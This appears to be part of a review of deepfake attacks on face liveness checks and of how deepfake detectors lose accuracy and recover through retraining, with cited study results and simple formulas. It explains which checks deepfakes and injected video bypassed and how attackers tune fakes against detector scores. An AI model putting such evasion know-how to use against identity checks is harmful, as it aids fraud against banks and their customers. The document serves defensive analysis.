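Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, tested the face checks that six large Chinese cloud vendors sold to app makers. They tried six published deepfake methods, assuming the attacker had just one photo of the victim. The table shows how often the most successful method got past the whole check, including the comparison with the victim's face.

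| Check | What the user does | Deepfakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Sends a selfie | Over 95% at two vendors |
| Silent video | Looks at the camera | Over 40% at every vendor tested, over 90% at one |
| Voice | Reads out random digits | Over 60% at one vendor |
| Action | Makes random movements | About 80% at one vendor |

Random requests added little protection. One vendor advertised a check that the user's lips matched the spoken digits, but its service accepted videos in which the lips didn't move at all. Another vendor did check the lips and at first stopped every deepfake, but about 60% got through when the researchers used source videos with the right lip movements. At the vendor in the last row, asking for four movements instead of one made no real difference.

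Good results on physical attacks didn't carry over to deepfakes either. A German service that had passed tests with two levels of presentation attack under the ISO/IEC standard accepted 84% of deepfakes when it gave users no instructions and 82% when it asked them to move.

Some of the services also often rejected genuine users. One accepted only 25% of real videos from a research dataset, and its deepfake check passed 37% of them but about 60% of the videos from one face-swapping method. The dataset may have suited these services poorly, but a check that passes fakes more often than real videos is measuring something other than authenticity.

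The researchers then attacked the apps of an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city government, using volunteers' accounts with their permission. All four apps accepted deepfakes. These results are several years old, and the vendors knew about them before publication, so we can't use them to judge how the same services would do today.

Later field evidence points to a different weakness. In *Living a Lie* (2024), Wang, Luo and Lau examined 18 face recognition libraries for mobile apps and found security flaws in more than half, mostly connected with the liveness check. An attacker could exploit them with few resources and no deepfake. The flaws affected about 40% of the 802 apps in which the researchers recognised a library. A better detector would not fix an app that lets an attacker bypass the detector.

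### Do gestures still help?

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, argues that face swapping defeats active liveness detection. That claim is fair for a service that checks only whether the user made the right movement. But a movement can also make a live swap harder to render, and a detector can look for the resulting errors.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this with six volunteers, who recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 with a live face swap. In each session, the volunteers held still for two seconds and then made five to nine random gestures. The researchers scored the frames with a deepfake detector that had not been trained on either of the two swapping tools. Its AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over all the gestures.

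Part of that gain may come from averaging over more video, because single gestures helped much less. The table gives the AUC for each kind.

| Request | Tool with a model trained for each face | Tool that works from a few photos |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two requests at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

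With only six people, most of these differences could be chance. The clearest difference is that covering the face made the photo-based tool harder to detect than holding still did. This is probably because the tool has a feature that leaves hands and other objects in front of the face untouched, but Firc and colleagues didn't test it with the feature switched off. Covering the face had worked well in an earlier study of older swapping software, so a request that helps detection can stop helping when the tools improve.

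The swaps also took slightly longer to pass each gesture check, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds, depending on the tool, compared with 3.1 for genuine users. Response time alone distinguished swaps from genuine users with a per-session AUC of 0.732. Some of the delay comes from the swapping software and the virtual camera, so faster hardware would probably shrink it. The full system missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions.

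### One detector for physical and digital attacks

A bank could run one detector for prints and masks and another for deepfakes, but an unfamiliar attack might get past both, and two detectors cost more to run than one. The 2024 challenge that followed Yu and colleagues' proposal tested whether a single model could detect both kinds of attack.

*Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results and describes the dataset, UniAttackData, which has 28,706 videos of 1,800 people, with two kinds of physical attack and 12 kinds of digital attack for each person. Half of the digital kinds edit the face, and the other half are adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image, calculated to mislead a network.

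The challenge had three tests. In one, training and testing both included all the broad types of attack. In another, teams trained on digital attacks and were tested on physical ones, and the third reversed this. Of the 136 teams that took part, 13 reached the final ranking, which gives one set of figures per team. The table shows some of these figures, in percent.

| Place | Missed attacks | False alarms | Average error (ACER) | AUC × 100 |
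|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 96.6 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 98.7 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 23.1 | 16.2 | 96.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 34.0 | 17.1 | 87.8 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 53.9 | 27.2 | 98.3 |
| 13 | 80.0 | 24.2 | 52.1 | 46.7 |

The top three teams all came from companies and did far better than the rest. Most of the others caught nearly all the attacks but rejected large numbers of genuine faces. The seventh-placed team ranked images almost as well as the third-placed team, as measured by AUC, but rejected more than half of the genuine faces. The organisers had set the thresholds using development data, and this team's threshold evidently didn't suit the test data.

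The winning team, from the Chinese company Meituan, used a fairly ordinary network and made its own examples of whatever the training data lacked. For the test on physical attacks, the team added moiré patterns to images to imitate a screen. For the test on digital attacks, it altered live faces and blended them back into the same picture, which leaves seams like those of a face swap. This is a sensible way to prepare for attacks that a team expects, but it shows little about how well a detector would handle unforeseen ones.

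The data have improved a lot since then. In *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the 2024 dataset lacked realistic masks and the most advanced generators. Its successor, UniAttackData+, has 697,347 videos of 2,875 people and covers 54 kinds of attack, 40 of them digital.

The improvement in detectors is harder to measure. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) reports an ACER of 2.10% in a follow-up challenge, slightly better than the 2024 winner. But *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods on part of UniAttackData+, and the lowest ACER is 28.09%. CFPL, one of the six, had an ACER of 29.60%, although its average error was about 3% in the four-dataset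 test of prints and replays. Competition teams tune their detectors heavily to one dataset, which may explain much of the difference between the 2.10% and 28.09% results.

A third result lies between these two. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Face Attack Detection via Fine-Grained Semantic Guidance*, trained detectors on attacks from 10 generation methods and tested them on data from 30. ResNet-50, the type of network that won in 2024, had an ACER of 17.1%. The researchers' own detector, which learned from written descriptions of the flaws in each training image, had an ACER of 12.3%. At that error rate, a bank would still need other protection against injected video.

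### Checking the camera as well as the picture

Several defences are meant to verify that a real camera has just recorded the video, but each depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to break.

| Defence | What it checks | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual-camera detection | How the camera reacts to unusual settings | Software reacts differently from hardware | The attacker imitates a real camera, or replaces the video at a later stage |
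| Sensor fingerprint | The noise pattern of one particular camera | The system already knows the user's camera | New customers, new phones, heavily compressed video |
| Controlled illumination | Reflections of colours that the screen flashes | A generator cannot produce the right reflections in time | Bright rooms, and swaps that keep the light on the attacker's face |
| Device attestation | Whether the phone and the app are unmodified | The phone's security hardware is sound | Devices without such hardware, and undiscovered flaws in those that have it |
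| Signed capture | Whether the video has changed since recording | The signature comes before any software can alter the video | A real camera pointed at a screen or a mask |

Virtual-camera detection has the most detailed published test. *Virtual camera detection* (2025), by Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues at Verigram, a vendor in Kazakhstan, describes a web page that requests a series of unusual picture sizes and frame rates from the camera, then records what the camera delivers and how long it takes. In one pair of example sessions, a real camera took about 60 times as long as a virtual one to make some of the changes, because it had to reconfigure its hardware.

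The researchers trained their models on part of a set of 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. They report an AUC above 0.9, but the error rates are less encouraging.

| Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

If all 500 attackers at the bank with 100,000 applicants used virtual cameras, the most lenient setting would catch 450 and reject about 14,500 genuine applicants. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues therefore recommend the method as one layer among several. The data also include 225 attacks from Linux computers but only nine genuine Linux sessions, so the model may look more accurate than it is if it learned to recognise Linux machines from their cameras' behaviour.

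The researchers thought falsifying the camera's responses would take more effort than it was worth. That effort may not deter attackers for long, because one skilled person can write a program that many others use. In most of the attack sessions, the camera's name was already missing or disguised.

A sensor fingerprint comes from tiny differences in how strongly each pixel of a camera responds to light:

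recorded brightness = true brightness × (1 + k) + random noise

The value of k differs from pixel to pixel and stays nearly constant over time, so a system can estimate the pattern from earlier pictures and look for it in a new one. In *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025), deepfakes passed a simple check for blinking and eye movement but failed the fingerprint test. The experiment doesn't show how well the test would work against someone who tried to copy the fingerprint.

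In controlled illumination, the screen flashes random colours while the camera films the face. For one point on the skin,

brightness = r × (a + g × s),

where r is how much light the skin reflects, a is the light in the room, s is the light from the screen, and g depends on the distance and angle of that point. Subtracting one frame from another removes the room light and leaves r × g × (s₁ − s₂). The values of g vary across a rounded face and much less across a flat print. In sunlight, the light from the screen makes so little difference that camera noise can hide it.

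An old recording will not show the right colours, but a live face swap might, because the attacker is sitting in front of the flashing screen. Li and colleagues describe a swapping method that takes the pose and lighting from the source video, so some of the reflected colour could carry over to the fake, which is the same weakness that gesture checks have.

With device attestation, a phone's security hardware vouches that the phone and the app are in their original state. Signed capture goes a step further and protects the video itself:

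signature = Sign(secret key, hash(video, random number))

The hash is a short code that changes if any part of the video changes. The bank sends the random number at the start of the session, so an old signed recording won't pass. A better face generator doesn't help the attacker get past the signature, because this method doesn't depend on how realistic the fake is.

However, a signature proves only that a camera recorded something. An attacker can play a deepfake on a good screen and film it with an unmodified phone, and the signature will be valid. This turns the injection attack back into a presentation attack, which leaves the traces of copying that older detectors look for. Signed capture and anti-spoofing detectors therefore work best together. The signature also depends on ordinary software security, which is often flawed. Wang, Luo and Lau found flaws in more than half of the libraries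 they examined.

Some services now rely less on the face. Kimery (2026), in *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing*, reports that the US government's shared login service began accepting digital driving licences in September 2026, as part of a wider move towards cryptographic and device-based defences. The issuing authority digitally signs each licence, so a fraudster cannot forge one just by generating a convincing picture.

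### The state of testing in 2026

ISO/IEC's presentation attack standard doesn't cover injection, so testers needed a separate one. In 2024 the European standards body CEN published a technical specification for injection testing, CEN/TS 18099, and ISO and IEC have been preparing an international standard. The European document treats the false data and their route into the system as separate parts of an attack. The distinction matters because a product may recognise a poor deepfake by any route but accept a good one by a route its makers overlooked.

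Few vendors have independent results so far. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that Idemia's product stopped every injection attack in a laboratory test in October 2026. As with the perfect scores in the Homeland Security tests, how much this result shows depends on the number of attempts. Attackers will also look for routes that the laboratory didn't try.

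Homeland Security has only recently added deepfakes to its own tests. The phase announced in July 2025 concentrated on photographs, displays and masks (Intelligence Community News, *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*). *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the department extended the programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents in September 2026. The announcement included no results. Future results will cover the defences around the camera only if the testers try to inject deepfakes into a complete product, rather than giving the files directly to a detector.

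### Fraud cases and vendors' growth figures

Li and colleagues cite one fraud against a face check, in which a group in China used deepfakes to get past a government-run system and issue fake tax invoices worth $76.2 million. The amount anyone lost may differ from that figure. Firc and colleagues cite a better-known case, in which an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's finance chief. That case shows that live deepfakes can fool people, but not whether they can fool liveness detectors.

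Two cases cannot show how common this kind of fraud is, and vendors' growth figures are a poor substitute. The number of attacks that a vendor reports is

sessions checked × share that are attacks × share of attacks detected.

If a vendor doubles its business and its detection rate rises from 30% to 60%, it will report four times as many attacks even if the share of attacks among its sessions hasn't changed. The vendor cannot count the attacks it missed, which are the ones that lead to fraud. Surveys of public concern are even weaker evidence of how common attacks are. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues support their claim that the threat is real with a vendor's finding that 72% of consumers worry daily about being misled by synthetic media. A bank would learn more from the number of confirmed frauds per 100,000 applications, with a record of how each attacker got in.

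## How fast do detectors of generated images and video lose accuracy?

In one study, the share of deepfakes that a detector caught fell by a third on a dataset made eight months after its training data. In others, detectors lost only a few points of AUC on newer generators, so no single yearly rate of decline fits these results. The biggest losses tend to come when a new kind of fake appears, and retraining recovers much of the lost accuracy once someone has collected examples of it.

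Unlike the Homeland Security tests, several studies of deepfakes and AI-generated images have run an unchanged detector on both older and newer fakes.

### Two deepfake datasets, eight months apart

*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, uses two versions of DeepSpeak, a dataset of real and fake videos of people talking to webcams. The first version came out in August 2024, and its makers generated the second in April 2025. Each shows about 200 people. The detector processes single frames with a ResNet-50 network, then uses a second network to analyse how the frames change over time.

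| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine videos rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 version | 2024 version | 0.997 | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| 2025 version | 2025 version | 0.998 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| 2024 version | 2025 version | 0.902 | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| 2025 version | 2024 version | 0.945 | 97.8% | 24.2% |

The researchers report that recall, the share of fakes caught, dropped by "over 30%" on techniques from six months later. Recall fell by 34.6 percentage points, or 35% of its original value, so the claim is correct in both absolute and relative terms. But the datasets were closer to eight months apart. The AUC of over 99.8% in the study's summary is for the detector trained on the newer data, so the drop did not start from that figure.

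Better generators probably explain only part of the loss. Just over half of the fakes in the newer test set are avatars, animated by software from a single still picture. The older version has none, so the test partly measures how well detectors handle a type of attack they haven't seen. Some of the newer dataset's face swaps also came from an older tool, SimSwap, from 2020, while the older dataset used FaceFusion, from 2023.

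The last row of the table points to another cause. The detector trained on the newer data rejected 24% of the genuine videos in the older dataset. Progress in generators can't explain errors on genuine videos, so the two datasets must differ in other ways too.

### Three years of images on X

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three specialised detectors and three general vision-language models, without further training, on images posted on X. It used Community Notes, which X users can attach to misleading posts, to find 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025. For each year, it added an equal number of genuine images with misleading captions. The table shows the share of AI-generated images that four of the six caught.

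| Model | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 (general) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

False-alarm rates were high but changed little over the three years. RINE flagged 30.5% of the genuine images overall, so by late 2025 it was flagging AI-generated images only slightly more often than genuine ones. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 54%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The steady false-alarm rates suggest that the fakes had changed, since a general change in the images on X would probably have changed those rates too.

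The study's main weakness is its labels. To infer how each image was made, the researchers used keywords in the notes and the judgement of Gemma 3, which was shown the note. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels. If wrong labels became more common over time, they would exaggerate the decline. Gemma 3 was also tested on images it had helped to label, which may have inflated its results.

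RINE lost about 35 percentage points over roughly two and a half years, about as much as the Turing Institute's detector lost in eight months. The difference in pace is weak evidence about the detectors, because the images on X came from a changing mix of old and new tools.

### Generators from 2025 and 2026

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the worst results in *AIGI-26*. Their benchmark has 253,200 images, half genuine and half made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. They ran 15 published detectors as released, and accuracy ranged from 39% to 55%. Twelve detectors caught fewer than 12% of the fakes, and one of those, AIDE, caught 0.1%.

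A different threshold would not have helped much. No detector exceeded 59.2% in average precision, a measure of ranking that needs no threshold, and guessing would score about 50% on this dataset. Even a detector published in 2026 caught only 0.1% of the fakes.

Compression may explain some of these failures. Ding and colleagues re-saved every image as a JPEG so that detectors couldn't use differences in file format, but the compression can also erase fine traces that generators leave.

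*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) found much smaller losses. It retrained several published detectors on one shared dataset and tested them on 33 generators, 14 of which came out after December 2024. RINE's average AUC was 0.856 on all 33 generators and 0.837 on the 14 newest. B-Free's dropped from 0.916 to 0.888, and SPAI's did not drop.

These comparisons understate the gap because the average over 33 generators includes the 14 newest. Without those, B-Free's average on the 19 older generators works out to about 0.94, so it lost about 5 points on the newest 14. By the same calculation, a detector called DINO-MAC lost about 10 points.

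RINE's small loss here is easier to reconcile with its large loss on X because RINE was retrained for this study and the results are AUCs, which don't reflect a badly placed threshold. In the Turing Institute's study, for example, an AUC of 0.902 went with a detection rate of 64%.

### Testing in order of release

Most benchmarks divide their data in a way that hides how much detectors lose accuracy on newer generators. Suppose a detector catches 98% of fakes from generators in its training data and 70% of fakes from later ones. If researchers split the images at random, every generator appears in both training and testing, so they measure 98%.

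A test that holds out whole generators at random is better but still too easy. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 came out two months apart in 2022, so a detector might train on one and be tested on the other. It might also train on a generator from 2024 and be tested on one from 2021, although no detector in use in 2021 could have trained on images from the later generator.

*AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) sorts 36 generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date into nine windows of four. A detector trains on the first window and is tested on the second, then trains on the first two and is tested on the third, and so on. Researchers at Adobe introduced this kind of test in 2023 with 14 generators and found a large drop in accuracy when generators with a very different design appeared.

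A follow-up study, *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini et al., 2025), tested four networks on the benchmark. The table gives the average AUC, multiplied by 100.

| Network | Generators already seen | Next window |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 99.3 | 94.6 |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 98.2 | 92.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.4 | 88.8 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 92.0 | 85.1 |

The detectors lost about 5 to 7 points on the next four generators. Better training reduced this loss: DINOv2's AUC on the next window rose to 97.4 when the researchers trained it for four times as long on images that had been compressed repeatedly, as happens on social media sites.

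The windows vary in length. One covers generators from March 2019 to November 2020, and another covers only November and December 2021. The benchmark retrains the detector before each new window, so these figures don't measure how a detector performs after several windows without retraining.

### A formula for decay

In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) tried to predict accuracy losses further into the future. They trained four small networks on six datasets from 2018 to 2024, in order of release, using eight methods of updating a network. Across more than 600 simulated runs, the average AUC on datasets released after those used for training was close to 0.5, no better than chance.

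They summarise the loss as

AUC after k steps = 0.5 + T_max × (T_decay)^k

T_max is the best result that any run achieved on the very next dataset, measured as the AUC above 0.5. It was 0.094, so the best AUC was 0.594. T_decay is the average share of the above-chance AUC that remains one dataset further on:

T_decay = average of (AUC two datasets ahead − 0.5) / (AUC one dataset ahead − 0.5)

Its value was 0.54, which means that a little under half of the remaining advantage disappears at each step.

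| k | 0.094 × 0.54^k | Predicted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.094 | 0.594 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.515 |

Fontana and colleagues conclude that even with the best strategy, detectors fall to random guessing within three steps, but nearly all the loss comes before the formula starts. The best continually updated detector had an AUC of 0.932 on the six datasets after training on them, while no run exceeded 0.594 on a dataset it hadn't been trained on yet.

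T_decay is also unreliable. If a detector has an AUC of 0.51 on the next dataset and 0.53 on the one after, the ratio of their margins above 0.5 is 3. If the second AUC is 0.48, the ratio is −2. Most AUCs on future datasets were close to 0.5, so small chance differences could produce large ratios that dominate the average.

A step is also not a fixed unit of time. The first two datasets are more than two years apart. The series also moves from face-swap videos to general pictures made with Stable Diffusion, and a detector can fail on such a change even if no time has passed. In the 2013 face anti-spoofing study, detectors trained on one dataset did no better than chance on another, although both datasets dated from 2012. DINOv2 reached an AUC of 0.946 on the next AI-GenBench window, so a larger network with more varied training data can do far better than 0.594 on generators it has never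 seen.

### Does age itself matter?

In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) tested a detector trained on face swaps against 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. He set out to show that detectors become less trustworthy as generators get newer, but concluded that release date has no independent effect.

A detector is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 90% of the videos it scores at 0.9 are fake. Calibration error had a correlation of 0.30 with release year, which was not statistically significant. When Biswas held the detector's AUC on each generator constant, the correlation fell to 0.01.

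This doesn't show that detectors keep their accuracy, because the analysis holds AUC constant and AUC is what decays. Even if AUC had fallen steeply every year, the method could still have found no effect of date. The finding is useful to someone who already knows how well a detector handles a generator, but an operator facing a new generator doesn't know that.

The correlation between release year and AUC is more relevant, and it is weak, at −0.30. A straight line fitted to Biswas's figures shows AUC falling by about 0.025 a year. With 21 generators, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.65 to +0.15, so the data are compatible with either clear decay or none.

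The kind of fake mattered much more:

| Kind of fake | Generators | Average AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | 6 | 0.91 | 0.82–0.95 |
| Reenactment | 6 | 0.64 | 0.43–0.82 |
| Entirely synthetic face | 9 | 0.63 | 0.43–0.77 |

The detector was trained to catch face swaps, and it did almost as well on the three face-swap tools from 2023 (average AUC 0.90) as on the three from 2016 to 2020 (0.91). But it did badly on some old fakes of other kinds. On Wav2Lip, a tool from 2020 that makes a face's lips match new speech, its AUC was 0.47.

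Adobe's result and the avatars in DeepSpeak are also consistent with accuracy dropping when a new kind of generator appears and changing less in between. This pattern is only slightly reassuring for operators, because new kinds of generator keep arriving.

### What retraining recovers

Retraining can repair even a very large loss, often with little data. Ding and colleagues retrained the published detectors on 12,660 of their images, which include only about 240 fakes per generator. AIDE's detection rate rose from 0.1% to 88.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 14%. The retrained detectors' accuracy ranged from 55% to 87%, so some designs barely improved. The test images came from the same 26 generators as the training images, so these figures measure how well retraining works on known generators, not how long the repair will last.

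Collecting suitable examples can be harder than running the training. Richings and colleagues found that their detector needed videos of about 100 different people from the newer dataset to reach its best results. Continuing to train the old detector worked better with only a few dozen people, but with 100 or more it was better to start again from a network trained on general images, apparently because what the old detector had already learned interfered with the new training. When both versions were trained on half of the new data, the one built on the old detector scored 61.7% on avatars and the one built on the general network scored 81.2%, on a measure that combines missed fakes and false alarms.

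Training only on new fakes takes little computation, but the detector may become worse at detecting old ones. In the follow-up study on AI-GenBench, this approach used 23% as much computation as retraining on everything, but the ResNet-50 network's AUC on past generators fell from 0.920 to 0.821. A compromise called replay also trains on some old images, with fewer from each generator as it ages. Replay used 43% as much computation as full retraining, and its average AUC on the next window was only 0.9 percentage points lower.

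Fontana and colleagues report a larger reduction in GPU time, with continual updating using about 155 times less than full retraining. Their best continually updated detector had an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.960 for full retraining. Much of the reduction comes from using less data, since the updated detectors saw at most 64,000 distinct images and the fully retrained ones had 5.8 million available. None of the update methods made the detectors better on the next dataset before they had trained on it.

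Training detectors on images from more generators may help limit this loss of accuracy. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) cites results from the Community Forensics benchmark, on which a detector trained on a dataset with eight generators had an accuracy of 81.8% and one trained on images from thousands of generators had 89.2%. The two detectors may also differ in other ways, so the number of generators may not explain the whole gain.

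Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, a company that sells a detector and keeps it current through an open competition. Some participants submit detectors, while others submit fakes and earn more if these fool the current detectors. BitMind tested three versions of its software, dated from November 2025 to April 2026, on output from recent generators that the oldest version had not trained on. From the oldest version to the newest, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on video. The later versions had trained on other output from those generators, so the gain measures how far the detector caught up with them after retraining.

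The company also ran the April version of its detector, unchanged, on fakes that participants made more than two months later. The detector caught 92.3% of the images and 80.0% of the videos, with no clear decline over the three weeks tested. That collection contains no genuine media, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. On a separate benchmark of media that circulated online in 2024, with false alarms limited to 1%, the detector caught 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos.

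Operators also have to notice when a detector needs retraining, usually without knowing which inputs are fake. Biswas suggests monitoring the average uncertainty of the detector's scores, which is highest when they are close to 0.5. For his main detector, this measure almost perfectly separated the 14 generators on which the scores were seriously misleading from the other seven. It tracked accuracy much less closely for one of the two other detectors he tried. He also measured each generator separately. A bank or social media site receives a mixture, so a new generator behind 1% of the traffic would hardly change the average.

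## Why do detectors fall behind, and when do they keep up?

Detectors fall behind mainly because attackers can change their methods once a detector is in use, while its developers get examples of the new attacks late. Mathematics also limits how well any detector can do against a good enough imitation, but many of the failures described so far happened well short of that limit.

### Flaws of known generators

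Detectors often rely on accidental flaws in fakes, such as the dots left by one printer or the seams left by one face-swapping tool, and the next printer or tool may not leave the same ones.

Generators lose their flaws even when nobody is trying to fool a detector, because users prefer realistic pictures. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove "overly smooth skin" and "oily facial sheens" from generated images because these flaws made the images look fake.

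Many of the remaining flaws are faint. A useful detector has to ignore compression and camera noise, but that tolerance can also make it miss faint flaws. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) proves that the more noise a detector must tolerate without changing its output, the lower its maximum possible AUC.

### Moving second and practising first

Suppose a bank can tune its detector to prints or to masks, and it then catches these shares of attacks:

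| | Attackers use prints | Attackers use masks |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to prints | 95% | 40% |
| Tuned to masks | 60% | 90% |

If the bank chooses first, attackers who learn of its choice will use the type of attack it catches least often. The bank's best option is then to tune the detector to masks, which catches 60% of attacks. If the attackers choose first and the bank can retune afterwards, it catches at least 90% with the same technology.

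Defenders of face logins have usually moved first, as Google did with its blink check. But Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on how fast each side adapts. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can write their messages around it. If its operator retrains it every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers have to plan for how the filter will react. In this model, the defender always has correct labels for the current data, but a bank doesn't know which of the applicants it accepted were impostors.

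Attackers can also test their fakes against a detector before using them. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this helps against a text detector from OpenAI. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught all the passages from the language model GPT-2, and about 92% after a program had paraphrased them. When the researchers made ten paraphrases of each passage and kept the one with the least suspicious score, the detector caught 80%.

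A limit on attempts, such as Face ID's five scans, does not stop attackers from practicing on another device. If each version of an attack has an independent 5% chance of passing, someone who can test 50 versions in private has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding one that works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers hidden instructions aimed at Google's Gemini models, warns that tests with fixed attacks often miss this kind of adaptation. Keeping a detector private makes practice harder, but it also keeps the detector from journalists and others who need it. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021) examines this trade-off.

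### Detectors as training signals

An attacker who can see a detector's scores can use them to train a generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, made this the basis of a way to build generators, and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. Training repeats two steps:

1. The detector D trains to tell genuine examples x from the generator's output G(z), where z is random noise.
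2. The generator changes its weights so that D gives its output a higher "genuine" score.

Both steps use one formula, which D tries to make as large as possible and G as small as possible:

average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

For a given generator, the best possible detector gives each input the score

D(x) = p_genuine(x) / (p_genuine(x) + p_generated(x)),

where the two p's are the probabilities of x among genuine and generated examples. If the generator becomes perfect, the two are equal and the score is 1/2 for every input, so the detector can only guess.

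Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches this point, but they assume ideal conditions, including networks with enough capacity and a detector that is optimal at every step. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the proof doesn't apply to real networks, because training adjusts their weights rather than the probabilities themselves. A real generator may therefore stop well short of perfection.

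Even so, training against detectors can make a generator's images much harder to detect. Ye and colleagues trained an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, by rewarding images that two existing detectors scored as real. They then scored its output with those two detectors and with two judges they had not used for the reward. The table shows the average "real" score, out of 100.

| Judge | Part of the reward? | Original generator | After training |
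|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | Yes | 40.9 | 70.6 |
| OmniAID | Yes | 21.3 | 37.9 |
| Effort | No | 14.9 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5, told to look for flaws | No | 43.0 | 92.8 |

The gains carried over to detectors that weren't part of the reward, so keeping a detector secret is only partial protection if similar ones are public. Some of the improvement may come from the ordinary training on examples that the researchers did first. Effort's average score stayed low, so the images had not become undetectable. The method needs only a detector's scores, not its inner workings.

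Defenders can use the same loop. BitMind's competition pays people for fakes that fool its detectors, and those fakes can then serve as training data.

### Late examples

Developers can't train a detector on a new attack until someone has noticed it, collected examples and labelled them. The attacks a detector misses are the hardest to collect, because they look like ordinary customers until someone discovers the fraud.

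The length of this delay can matter as much as the quality of the detector. The Turing Institute's detector caught 98.7% of familiar deepfakes and 64.2% of newer ones. Suppose a drop that large happened once a year, every attacker switched at once, and retraining restored the old rate. The detector would then catch 81% of attacks over the year with a six-month delay before retraining, and 96% with a one-month delay.

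Detector developers can react fastest to public generators. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes an asymmetry that favours detector designers, who can query an AI system to learn what its output looks like. They could start doing this with a public image generator on the day of its release, but they have no such access to someone who makes masks for a few criminals.

### A limit on every detector

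Faster retraining can't help if genuine and generated inputs are too alike. For example, a detector might see only one sentence at a time, and human and generated sentences might differ only in how often they are short, medium or long.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Generated | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the differences:

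TV = ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. It also equals the largest gap, over all groups of sentences, between a group's share of the generated text and its share of the human text. Here that group is the long sentences, which make up 30% of the generated text and 20% of the human text.

Sadasivan and colleagues derive their limit from this property. At any threshold, a detector flags some group of inputs. Its false-alarm rate f is that group's share of genuine inputs, and the share of fakes it catches is the group's share of generated inputs. The gap between them can't exceed TV, so

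share of fakes caught ≤ f + TV.

The AUC is the area under the curve of fakes caught against f, as f goes from 0 to 1. The limit keeps this curve below a line that starts at TV and reaches 1 when f = 1 − TV. The area above the line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)² / 2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the matching result that the average of the two error rates is never below (1 − TV)/2.

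| TV | Highest AUC | Most fakes caught at 1% false alarms | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |

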